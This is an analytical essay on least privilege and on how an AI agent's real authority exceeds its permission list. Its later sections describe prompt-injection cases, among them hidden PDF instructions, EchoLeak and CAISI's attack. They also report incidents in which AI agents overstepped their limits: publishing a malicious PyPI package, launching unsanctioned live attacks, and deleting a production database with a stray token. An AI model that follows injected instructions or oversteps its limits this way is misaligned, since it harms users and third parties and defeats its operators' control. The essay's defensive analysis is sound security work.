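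Standard JavaScript has no way to load a module in its own environment. A proposal called Compartments would add one, but it is only at Stage 1, an early step in JavaScript's standards process. Developers can instead use Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language in which code can affect the outside world only through objects it receives. It traces back to Caja, a 2009 Google project. An earlier attempt to standardise the main features stalled.

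The tool LavaMoat applies Hardened JavaScript to existing packages. It runs each package in a separate environment and generates a policy file that lists the functions and other packages each one may use. If Bob's entry does not include the file functions, his attempt to load them fails with an error. The policy is most useful when an attacker adds malicious code to a package in an update, because the new code may need something that the old policy does not allow. If the package was already malicious when LavaMoat generated the policy, a developer would have to notice the suspicious entry.

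Like an access matrix, the policy file lists permissions but doesn't show what a program can cause through other programs. In Van Cutsem's example, one package is not allowed to use the compression library but is allowed to call a second package that can. Whether the first package can get data compressed depends on the second package's code. A developer who reads each entry separately could miss this, just as Karger and Herbert's security officer would miss Bob.

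Module isolation also does not stop attacks through install scripts, which npm runs when a developer adds a package, before the application starts. Van Cutsem says that most attacks currently use these scripts. LavaMoat has a separate tool that blocks them unless the developer approves them. Van Cutsem expects attackers to move to the modules' own code as this defence spreads.

Several companies use these techniques in products. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, runs plug-ins under LavaMoat, and Moddable uses Compartments for scripts that customers write for their own devices. Firefox uses membranes to separate websites from the browser's privileged code, and Salesforce uses them to isolate parts of its interface. Figma, a design tool, has used them for plug-ins from other developers. These examples show that the patterns are practical in large products, but they don't show how many attacks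 the patterns have prevented.

### Existing software, speed and programmers' time

Polaris and LavaMoat show that people can limit old software without rewriting it. But a limit imposed from outside must still allow everything the software does. An email program needs access to the address book and the ability to send messages, and a virus needs little else. Separating those two permissions would require changes inside the program.

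Each forwarder adds at least one step to every request, and a membrane also has to create new forwarders. Miller notes that the simple membrane in his dissertation is not efficient enough for practical use. Measurements from Capsicum, which adds capabilities to Unix, suggest that the basic protection can add little overhead. Its system calls took a few percent longer than ordinary ones, and running the compression program `gzip` in isolation added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds. These figures are for isolating whole programs, so they don't show how much a membrane around thousands of JavaScript objects would slow a program.

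The extra work for programmers may be the larger burden. Capsicum's designers found that the isolation methods on existing platforms required from a few hundred lines of code or policy to 22,000 lines of C++. Small facets also need maintenance. If the application in Van Cutsem's example passes single functions to the modules Alice and Bob, and both later need to know the log's size, a programmer has to change every place that passes or receives those functions. He therefore groups the functions into a "reader" object and a "writer" object, so that a new function can be added to both without changing how Alice and Bob receive the objects.

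Miller thinks much of this work is good programming anyway, since dividing a program into parts that know little about one another also makes it easier to maintain. He reports, on what he calls anecdotal evidence, that several people who learned to program with capabilities kept doing so when security did not matter. The benefit is greater for new programs than for old ones, whose authors may have relied for years on every part being able to reach every other.

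## What "least" can mean

A program with no authority would be safe but useless. Miller writes that least authority by definition includes adequate authority for the job. His example is the card game Solitaire, which needs processor time, memory, a window to draw in, the player's mouse clicks and access to one file for saving the score. On a conventional desktop it runs with all the player's rights, so it could also search their email or delete their documents. If the player runs it as an applet instead, with almost no rights, it cannot save the score.

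### Enough authority at the right time

Solitaire needs the score file only when the player saves a game. An administrator writing a policy before the game starts would not know which file the player will choose. To be sure that saving works, the policy would have to cover every file the player might choose, for as long as the game runs. Miller proposes providing authority "just-in-time" instead of "just-in-case", as a trusted file dialog does.

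Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2004), in *The Structure of Authority*, argue that this is why attempts to handle security separately from the rest of a program have failed. A separate security layer cannot determine the least authority a program needs, because nobody knows how much is adequate until a person or another program makes a request. The layer therefore has to allow everything the program might ever be asked to do.

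What counts as "least" also depends on how the program is designed. The Unix command `cp` opens files by name, so even its least authority covers every file the user might name, whereas `cat` needs access to only two files. To reduce the authority `cp` needs, a programmer has to change how it receives its files, because an administrator who tightened the policy would stop it from copying some of the files users name.

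### The case for a central policy

A single request is enough to judge what access is adequate for one job, but not what several grants allow in combination. Suppose an employee gives an assistant program access to the salary file on Monday, to incoming email on Tuesday and to outgoing email on Wednesday. Each grant suits that day's job, but by Wednesday a stranger's email might get the program to send out the salaries.

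For this reason, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a central limit on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. An organisation's security staff would forbid certain combinations outright, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something, all in one session. The ban would continue after the agent gave up its access to the sensitive data, because what it had read might still be in its memory. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines a wider version of the problem, in which permissions held by different agents across an organisation combine in ways that nobody approving one request for one agent can see.

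People may also judge poorly when a program asks for permission. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but such a high rate suggests that the prompts filter out little. A file dialog avoids this problem because the user picks a file for their own purposes and never has to judge a request.

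A central system might also have more information about the task than Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro assumed. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations give people permissions by role only because nobody could set new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it can be unclear how to divide a task into permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more than the user intended. It recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent and also by their false denials, which are failures to provide adequate authority.

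Software can also try to predict what a user would allow. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) was right 94.4% of the time for its high-confidence predictions, but only 66.9% of the time when it had no record of the user's earlier choices. Even when a prediction is right, the user may allow more or less than the task needs.

The case for central policy is therefore stronger for setting limits that no request may exceed than for deciding what to grant within them, where the argument of Miller and colleagues still applies.

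### Jobs with more than one smallest set

A job can have more than one minimal set of privileges, although the 1975 principle's phrase "the least set of privileges" suggests that there is only one. For example, a program that has to deliver a weekly report to a manager could email it or save it in a shared folder. Permission to send email is sufficient, and so is permission to write to the folder, but neither includes the other.

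Mathematicians distinguish "minimal" from "least". A sufficient set of permissions is minimal if the job fails when any one of them is removed. It is least if every other sufficient set contains it. The report program has two minimal sets, {email} and {folder}, but no least set, because the only set contained in both is empty, and the program can't deliver anything without permissions. In general, a job has a least set only if the permissions common to all its sufficient sets are sufficient by themselves.

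Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, found cases in the Android phone operating system where an app could request either of two permissions to use the same function. One telephone function, for example, accepted permission to learn the phone's approximate location or permission to read the phone's state.

Comparing effects instead of permissions resolves some of these cases. With one exception, every function that accepted the approximate-location permission also accepted the precise-location permission. The two are listed separately, but an app that knows the phone's precise location also knows its approximate location, so the approximate permission gives less authority.

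Comparing effects doesn't settle the choice between email and the folder. Email would let the program send anything to anyone, and the folder would let it overwrite files that colleagues rely on, so somebody has to decide which is worse. Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving each kind of access a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent is charged by weight for as long as it holds the access, and the charge rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination.

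They accept that the values are arbitrary but say that the order need not be. However, agreeing that writing is more powerful than reading does not always determine how the alternatives rank. With their example weights, permission to read four files has a total weight of 4, and permission to write to one has a weight of 3. If writing had a weight of 5, the four reads would have the lower total. Email and the folder would probably both count as writing, so the weights alone would not rank one above the other.

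### One strong permission and twenty weak ones

Suppose two programs produce sales statistics. The first has twenty permissions, each for a fixed query that reads one table in a database. The second has one permission, to send commands to a shell that runs under an administrator's account. The second program has fewer permissions but far more authority, because it can use the shell to run all twenty queries and also to delete the tables, email them to a competitor or install other software.

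The comparison depends on what the shell can do. If the shell's account could open only one empty folder, the second program would have less authority than the first, even though its permission would still be described as "permission to use a shell".

Cloud services make counting harder still. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, the single policy entry `s3:*` allows every operation on a storage service, more than a hundred in all. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) expands such entries, known as wildcards, and counts each operation separately. But a single operation can also give a program access to many others. For example, `sts:AssumeRole` lets a program take on another role and do whatever that role may do.

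### Studies of unused permissions

Researchers usually measure a program's excess permissions as G − U, where G is the set of permissions it has been granted and U is the set it uses. They can work this out from the program's code and its list of permissions, without studying any other program.

Felt and colleagues applied the method to 940 Android apps, most of them among the most popular in October 2010. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 functions, so they tested the system and found 1,259 functions that checked for a permission. Their tool, Stowaway, then identified which functions each app could call and which permissions it might need.

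About a third of the apps requested more than that. More than half of these had just one unnecessary permission, and only 6% had more than four. Felt and colleagues checked a random sample of 40 apps by hand and confirmed 39 of the 42 permissions that Stowaway had marked as unnecessary. They concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but were confused by poor documentation. They thought the poor documentation probably resulted from Android's lack of a central access policy.

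Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. They found excess permissions in 376 of them, or 47.7%. Applications had a median of nine permissions and needed a median of one. The averages were much higher because 184 applications used wildcards, but the paper gives two different sets of averages, so the medians are safer to use. Twelve applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, for example by switching off an activity log, and none of the twelve needed those permissions.

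Yeboah-Duako and Datta also removed the excess permissions from some of the applications and ran them again. They attributed only one failure to the removals, although they had to test some functions in a simulated version of AWS. Their tool can miss operations a program performs through another developer's library or a direct web request, so some permissions it counts as excess may be necessary.

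The version of Android in the first study had only 134 permissions, while one careless wildcard on AWS can grant nearly as many or more. The two results therefore do not show that developers became less careful between 2011 and 2026.

### What the subtraction leaves out

A program can use every permission it has and still have excess authority. The table compares the two statistics programs with the form program from the office computer, assuming that the records service doesn't check whose address the form program is changing.

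| Program | Permissions granted | Permissions used | Unused | What it can cause beyond its job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form program | 1 | 1 | 0 | A false address for any employee |
| Statistics program with a shell | 1 | 1 | 0 | Anything else the administrator's account can do |
| Statistics program with queries | 20 | 18 | 2 | Disclosure of two more tables |

Only the last program has any excess by the usual measure, yet it is probably the least dangerous of the three. That measure counts a permission as entirely necessary if the program uses it at all, so a malicious program that used all its permissions to steal data would have no excess.

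Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, describe a more ordinary example, in which an app needs only the names in a phone's address book but retrieves every detail of every contact. The app uses its permission to read contacts, so the subtraction does not reveal the excess. They checked 9,875 widely used Android apps for several such signs of unnecessary data handling, as well as unnecessary permissions, and found at least one sign in 76% of them.

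The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the form program has an unused right to read the address file, and the records service returns any address it requests. Removing that right would improve the form program's score, but the program could still get every address from the service.

Stowaway's errors came from similar gaps. Two of its three false alarms were for apps that ran shell commands, because Stowaway had not linked those commands to the permissions they needed. It also could not tell when an app needed a permission in order to send a message to another app. Even if it could, the count would not include what the second app did with the message.

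Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" to include what it can cause through any login or server it can reach. They point out that a system that issues access rights can measure only the rights it has issued, not those already stored in the agent's tools or what a confused deputy might do for the agent. A measure of excess authority would have to subtract the effects the job needs from all the effects the program can cause, and both are harder to list than permissions.

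### Whether persuasion makes authority unlimited

It may be impossible to list everything a program can cause if people can act on its output. A solitaire game needs permission to draw in its window, where it could display a warning that the disk is about to fail unless the player types a certain command. If the player types it, the game has caused whatever the command does. The game is allowed to display text, so this is not a covert channel, and Miller's definition does not exclude it.

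The general objection has four steps:

1. Authority includes the effects a subject causes through others.
2. A message might persuade its reader to do anything the reader can do.
3. Anyone who can send a message therefore has authority over everything its reader controls.
4. Almost every useful program can show or send a message to somebody.

If this is right, almost every program has enormous authority, and the only way to reduce it much is to stop programs from communicating. Least privilege, in the narrow sense of direct permission, avoids this problem.

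One reply is to count only the effects that the reader's known behaviour allows, as Miller's behaviour-based bound does. If the records service's code accepts only changes of address, no message can make it reveal a salary, so the second step is false for that reader. This requires checking the reader's code, and rechecking it after every update. The approach works much less well when the reader is a person. A company could assume that its staff never type commands from a pop-up window, but the analysis would then depend on how well they were trained.

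Another reply is to treat people as subjects whose behaviour is uncertain and limit what they can do. Suppose a clerk can approve payments of up to £500 alone, and larger payments need a second signature. A fraudulent caller who persuades the clerk can get £500, but would have to persuade two people to get more. The analyst doesn't need to know how gullible the clerk is. Parkinson and colleagues take much the same approach to AI agents. They assume that anything an agent reads might make it act against its user, and rely on limits enforced outside the agent.

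This reply restricts honest work too. Under the limit that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent that has read both public comments and private code cannot write to a public code repository in the same session. A user who wants to publish some of that code needs an exception or a trusted way to hand the work to another session. The reply also offers little protection when the reader's job requires broad powers, as a system administrator's does.

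The remaining reply is to grade authority by likelihood. Solitaire is very unlikely to persuade a player to erase a disk, so that effect would count for little, while an effect the game could cause without anyone's help would count in full. This fits how people ordinarily ignore remote risks, and it could help an administrator choose between email and the shared folder.

But nobody has reliable figures for these likelihoods, and an attacker can change them. If a false warning persuades one person in a hundred, independently, the chance that it persuades at least one of 500 people is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Past behaviour is also a poor guide, since the 93% approval rate for the coding agent's prompts does not measure how often users would approve a malicious request. Grading by likelihood also gives up the guarantee that a correct bound can provide, such as that Bob cannot change the password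 file, and shows only that he is unlikely to do so.

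## Why permissions understate what AI agents can cause

A language model only produces text. Every effect an AI agent has, such as changing a file or sending an email, happens because other programs carry out what its model writes. People who deploy agents usually describe an agent's permissions as a list of the tools it may call. The list does not show what each tool's program does when called, or who uses the result afterwards.

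### A tool call, step by step

Suppose the office replaces its form program with an agent that handles address changes by email. A developer gives the agent a tool named `change_address`, and an employee called Jones writes to say that she has moved. The change takes five steps:

1. A host program sends the model Jones's email, along with each tool's name, purpose and expected arguments.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and gives the arguments for it.
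3. The host checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. Some hosts also apply a policy or ask a person for approval.
4. The host passes the call to a server, the program that runs the tool. The server logs in to the records service with its own credentials and requests the change.
5. The server returns a result, and the host adds it to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a final answer.

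In step 2, the model's output might look like this:

```
tool: change_address
employee: Jones
address: 12 Mill Lane
```

Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The major model providers have all adopted it, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of a public registry of MCP servers.

The model holds no credentials at any step. The records service checks the server's account, which may have rights to far more than Jones's address. *Same Name, Different Server* discusses two ways this goes wrong. With ambient authority, the server applies its own rights to whatever request arrives. With token passthrough, the server forwards an access token (a secret string that proves a right) to another service. Both undermine the assumption that a tool acts only within the scope the user granted.

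### How effects exceed the permission list

A tool's credentials may give it more access than its user has. Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrated this with a mock medical assistant. The assistant's one tool fetched medical histories by patient number. It could read every patient's record and did not check who had logged in. When the test patient asked for another patient's history, the assistant supplied it. Quarkslab then added an instruction telling the model to fetch only the logged-in patient's records. The direct request now failed, but a web page containing hidden instructions still led the assistant to reveal another patient's history.

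The assistant had the same one-item permission list throughout. Quarkslab used a small model from 2024, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow such a page. But the tool would have released the records to any model that sent it the patient's number.

Some tools accept a program as an argument. A reviewer can work out what `change_address` could do from its two arguments. A tool named `run_query` might take only one, a command in the database language SQL, but that command could read, alter or delete a table. A shell tool can do even more, as the statistics program in the previous section showed. The host's check in step 3 offers little protection, because it can confirm that the argument is text but not what the text will do.

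*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP applications and found that functions for using the operating system and the network were widespread. A tool's code may fix in advance which command it runs, so a reviewer often has to read that code to find out whether a model could run any command through the tool.

An agent's output can also be run as a program after the call has finished. If an agent can write to a shared folder and a scheduled job runs every script in that folder, the agent can do whatever the job's account can do. The agent never sends the job a message. It influences the job because the job has permission to read the folder, as in Spiessens's example of Alice drawing what she reads from Bob. Someone who traced only the agent's own permissions would find its access to the folder but miss what it can cause through the job.

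Other agents can act on text without running it as a program. If one agent comments on a bug report, the comment may lead a second agent that reads it to use tools the first does not have. People also act on comments, so the problem of persuasion from the previous section applies here too.

A tool can also influence an agent. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious cases in a public registry, including a tool whose description tells the model to call `mark_email_as_handled` after finishing its current task. The instruction may have been a convenience rather than an attack. Because the model reads tool descriptions in step 1, a description can cause a tool call before the model has called the tool described.

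Tools that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent with one tool that reads private files and another that sends messages can copy a file into a message and send it to a stranger, which neither tool could do alone. In the take-grant model, this is the "pass" rule, with the agent as the subject that reads from one place and writes to another. The two tools' servers may be connected only through the agent.

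*Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrated this effect with MCP servers by extracting sensitive financial data through an integration that appeared benign. Ugochukwu's *Designing Safe Agent Permissions* (2026) describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues propose banning much the same combination.

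Reviewing an agent's tools one at a time misses what they can do in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 tools make 190 pairs, not counting longer chains.

### One permission list and two build servers

Suppose a software team gives an agent three permissions: to read reports in the team's issue tracker, to comment on them, and to push code to a branch, which is a separate line of changes in the code repository. Nobody reviews this branch. The agent has direct access to two objects, the tracker and the repository.

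A build server runs the branch's scripts to compile and test the code whenever the branch changes. The server holds keys to a database and to a package registry, from which forty other machines automatically install each new version of the team's package. A script written by the agent could therefore change the build server, alter the database and publish a new version of the package, which the forty machines would install and run.

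Now suppose the team has the server run the scripts in an isolated container with no keys and no network connection. The scripts can then affect only the container.

| What the agent can affect | Server with keys | Isolated container |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker and repository | 2 | 2 |
| Place where the scripts run | 1 | 1 |
| Database | 1 | 0 |
| Package registry | 1 | 0 |
| Machines that install the package | 40 | 0 |
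| Total | 45 | 3 |

The agent's permission list is the same before and after the change, so an auditor who reviewed only that list would not see that the agent's authority had fallen from 45 objects to 3.

The registry key accounts for most of the difference. If the team removed only that key, the agent could affect four objects, assuming it had no other route to the 40 machines. If the team removed only the database key, the agent could still affect 44 objects.

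These totals assume that no person acts on the agent's output. If a developer runs a command from one of the agent's comments, the command could affect anything the developer can change. The total for the container also assumes that no program takes the finished package out and publishes it. If the build server did so with its own keys, the agent could again affect the forty machines.

Both totals are behaviour-based bounds. They cover any script the agent might write, but calculating them requires knowing what the build server and the forty machines do with that script. They also count every object equally, although losing the database might do more damage than a fault on several of the machines.

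### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

Prompt injection occurs when an agent takes instructions from the material it reads. Nik Kale, an engineer, gives an example in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls, then triggers a password reset. The agent's credentials are valid and every call passes its checks, but the user asked for neither action.

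Kale compares the agent to Hardy's compiler because both use their own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Whoever wrote the PDF cannot change the customer's address but can cause the agent to change it. The logs would show only an agent using tools it was allowed to use.

Ugochukwu describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclosed in 2025. A malicious email could make Copilot send internal documents to an attacker's server without any action by the user.

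In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time. The attack could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The user might have wanted help with only one website, but the login sessions for the others were available too.

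Unlike a model, Hardy's compiler received the name of the debugging file separately from the source code, so a programmer could change how users supplied the file. A model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the PDF as one body of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore instructions in some of them, but training does not guarantee that the model will ignore them.

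Hardy's remedy, in which the user supplies a capability for the file, also helps less here. The agent in Kale's example may need permission to update many customers' addresses, and its job may include working out which address to change. The attacker doesn't have to supply a capability, because the agent already has the one required for the attack.

The most important difference is that a careful programmer could read the compiler's code and establish what it would do with any file name. A model's output depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can reliably work out from those numbers how the model will respond to every possible text, so developers have to rely largely on tests.

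If an agent resists all 1,000 malicious documents in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar documents would produce about 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that attackers use documents like those in the test, but they have good reason to look for different ones.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the model it began releasing in September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. That should make successful attacks less common, but it does not limit what an attacker could do with the agent's tools after one succeeds.

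Behaviour-based bounds lose much of their advantage when nobody can check how a model will behave, because the analyst has to assume that the agent might make any call its tools accept, with any arguments. Ordinary code further along the route can still narrow the bound, as the isolated container does. But if the next program is another agent, the analyst has to make the same assumption about it. In a chain of mostly agents, the behaviour-based bound may be little tighter than the topology-based one.

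Employers delegate work to employees whose behaviour they cannot check in this way either, but they also limit what one employee can do alone, as with the clerk whose larger payments need a second signature. If two agents run the same model, a second agent's approval may add less protection than a second person's, because a document that misleads one agent may well mislead the other.

Agents can also misuse their permissions when nobody is trying to mislead them. Ugochukwu cites a review of 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, 344 of which were verified as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those 344 (about 55%), an autonomous system caused harm in live operations without an attacker. This suggests that looking only for confused deputies would miss many failures, although the figure does not show how often agents fail in this way, because public reports are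 not a random sample.

### Studies of tools in use

Agents increasingly use tools that directly modify something outside the agent. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over that period. The increase means that a mistaken call is more likely to change something. It doesn't measure excess authority, because users presumably wanted many of these changes.

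The programs behind the tools also change. *Same Name, Different Server* found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed their advertised descriptions, packages or network addresses between versions. Two in five had done so without changing any identifier. 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name.

The paper calls these moves the closest visible equivalent of a "rug pull", in which a server changes what a tool does after a user has approved it. A harmless change of hosting company could look the same, so the 370 cases can't all be assumed to be attacks. The registry does not keep versions of tool definitions, so an analyst who checked a tool in March cannot use the registry to confirm that its definition is the same in September. If the definition had changed, the agent's permission to call the tool would still look the same.

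Researchers have more evidence about what tools contain than about their effects. *Exposed by Design* (2026) identified only one earlier study that tested live servers at scale. Another study it reviewed classified tools from 67,057 registry entries by looking for patterns in their definitions. This method can identify a tool that sends email, but not who will receive the email or what they will do with it. Those effects depend on where someone installs the tool and what else is connected to it.

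### A package that ran on 15 systems

In the build-server example, forty machines install whatever the registry offers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes something similar during a test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were asked to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

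In one of these runs, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to scan them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a place the model had set up, and the model used them to access more of the company's systems. Anthropic says the model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

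A PyPI account gave the model permission to publish the package, but not to use any of the 15 systems. The model affected those systems because they downloaded and ran the package. Credentials stolen from one of them then let the model use some of the company's systems directly. A list of the model's permissions when it published the package would therefore have omitted both the 15 systems and the access it gained later.

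Mythos 5 was running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic usually adds to its public models, which Anthropic says would have blocked this behaviour. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making the model behave as intended). But *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Anthropic's later analysis also found fault with the model's conduct. The cause matters for preventing another incident, but it doesn't change how much authority the model had. Once it had an open connection, it could reach the 15 systems, whether or not it did so.

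### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also had an incident when it ran one cybersecurity test challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI explains that AISI meant to authorise attacks only within a simulated network. However, AISI had allowed the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had not explicitly told them how they could use that access. The agents therefore had more authority than AISI intended before any of them did anything wrong.

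A commentator quoted by IT Brief UK said one attack failed because a person noticed the bad code and refused it. In the build-server example, the equivalent person would be whoever decides whether to install the package on the forty machines. An analyst could exclude those machines from the agent's authority only by relying on that person to refuse.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that involved no live systems. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which harms people through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The attacks were outside the scope of the test.

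AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. It also rewrote the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI said the main limitation of the test was that the model might have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation.

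These percentages measure how often the models attacked, not how much they could have affected. The models' authority in the simulation depended on what AISI let them reach. Rewriting the instructions could change how often Astra attacked the simulated internet targets, but those targets stayed within its authority as long as it could reach them.

The results also show that tests in one setting are a poor basis for a bound in another. OpenAI says that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and professional computer environments. AISI found that Astra was more likely than Sol to take unsanctioned actions in its simulation. Both findings may be correct, because the tasks and safeguards differed. But an analyst who relied on OpenAI's comparison would have predicted AISI's result wrongly.

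### A permission nobody meant to grant

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 was different because the agent had direct permission to do it. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and stored its data with Railway, a hosting company. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 to work on its staging environment, where developers try out changes.

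The agent ran into a problem with a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. The single request took nine seconds and removed both the live database and the backups stored with it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could delete data. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the rules did not change what the token allowed.

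The agent could read the file containing the token, and anyone who had the token could use it. Railway's service carried out an operation that the token permitted. No other program had to run the agent's output or misuse its own permissions. PocketOS had underestimated the agent's permissions because it did not know what the token allowed. A full list of the token's rights would have included that operation.

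Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could restrict a token to a workspace, a project or an environment. The process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious, and PocketOS's token covered the whole account.

A token restricted to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion. But Crane needed to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, that would have required a token with access to the live environment. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there, so the agent might still have been able to delete the database with one of them.

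Crane initially restored the service from a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway then made volumes deleted in this way recoverable for 48 hours (Railway, 2026). Tokens that could delete a volume before still can, but a single request can no longer destroy the data immediately.

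## Ways to limit what AI agents can cause

Railway's change limited the damage a deletion could do without making its tokens less powerful. Most designs for limiting AI agents instead restrict the requests an agent can make. Researchers usually test these designs by planting malicious instructions in material the agent reads and counting how often the attacks succeed. That count doesn't measure authority, because a design can stop almost every planted instruction without reducing what the agent can cause.

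The build server example from the previous section shows the difference between what an agent is permitted to do and what it can cause. The agent could only read and comment on bug reports and push code to a branch, but it could affect 45 objects because the server ran the agent's code with keys to a database and a package registry. The example is invented, so the totals for each design come from reasoning, not tests.

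### Identities, roles and short-lived tokens

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises organisations to give every agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a written purpose. If several agents share one secret, investigators cannot tell which of them acted, and revoking one agent's access becomes slow and unreliable. An agent keeps the same identity for every task, but its rights change. Each role covers a small piece of work, such as drafting a ticket, and reading and writing belong to separate roles. When a job needs more, the agent receives the extra right for that job only, then returns to its basic role.

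The guidance describes how an agent's permissions tend to grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first job seems to need only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, grants more write access than intended, and rarely reviews the grant. Microsoft also advises organisations to analyse an agent's roles together, because access to email, files, tickets and code can look harmless when each system is considered separately. The guidance doesn't include measurements of how well its advice works.

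The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, in the revision of 28 July, apply some of the same ideas to tools. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to another service without sharing a password. When an agent's host program calls an MCP server over the web, it gets a token as follows:

1. The host calls the server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scopes the request needs. A scope is a labelled group of rights, such as `files:read`.
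2. The host sends the user to an authorisation server, which asks for consent.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for those scopes.
4. The host repeats its call with the token. The MCP server must check that the token was meant for it and not for some other server.

If a later call needs `files:write`, the server refuses again and names the missing scope, and the host requests a new token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids token passthrough, so a server that calls another service must use a separate token for that service. A thief who steals a token for the calendar server therefore cannot use it at the payroll server. But the separate token may carry the MCP server's own rights. The server must then decide which of those rights to use for each user's request, which is the problem Hardy's compiler had.

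The rules also let scopes build up. When the host asks for a new token, it should request the new scopes plus all those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that supports the protocol, says this is because agents' tasks may run for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. That is a good reason not to make the user start again, but an agent that needed to write one file in the morning may still be able to write files in the afternoon. Microsoft, by contrast, advises dropping back to a basic role. If a server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the host requests every scope the server lists.

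The protocol recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. But they do little about a single bad request, which can do damage before even a short-lived token expires. For example, an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

All of these measures limit permission. Suppose the software team gives its agent a token that lasts ten minutes and allows only pushes to one branch of the repository. The agent can still push a script to that branch, and the build server will run it with the server's own keys, even if the token expires before the build begins. The agent can therefore still affect 45 objects.

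Microsoft also advises every downstream service to check roles and scopes again on each call. In this example, the database would check the build server's key, find it valid and allow the change. The second check would help if the build server had to present the agent's token instead of its own keys and the scripts could not reach those keys. The database and the registry would then refuse, and the total would fall to 3.

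### Rules on tool names and arguments

A token for a tool usually doesn't limit what the agent may ask the tool to do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call, including its arguments, against a list of rules. It blocks any call that no rule allows.

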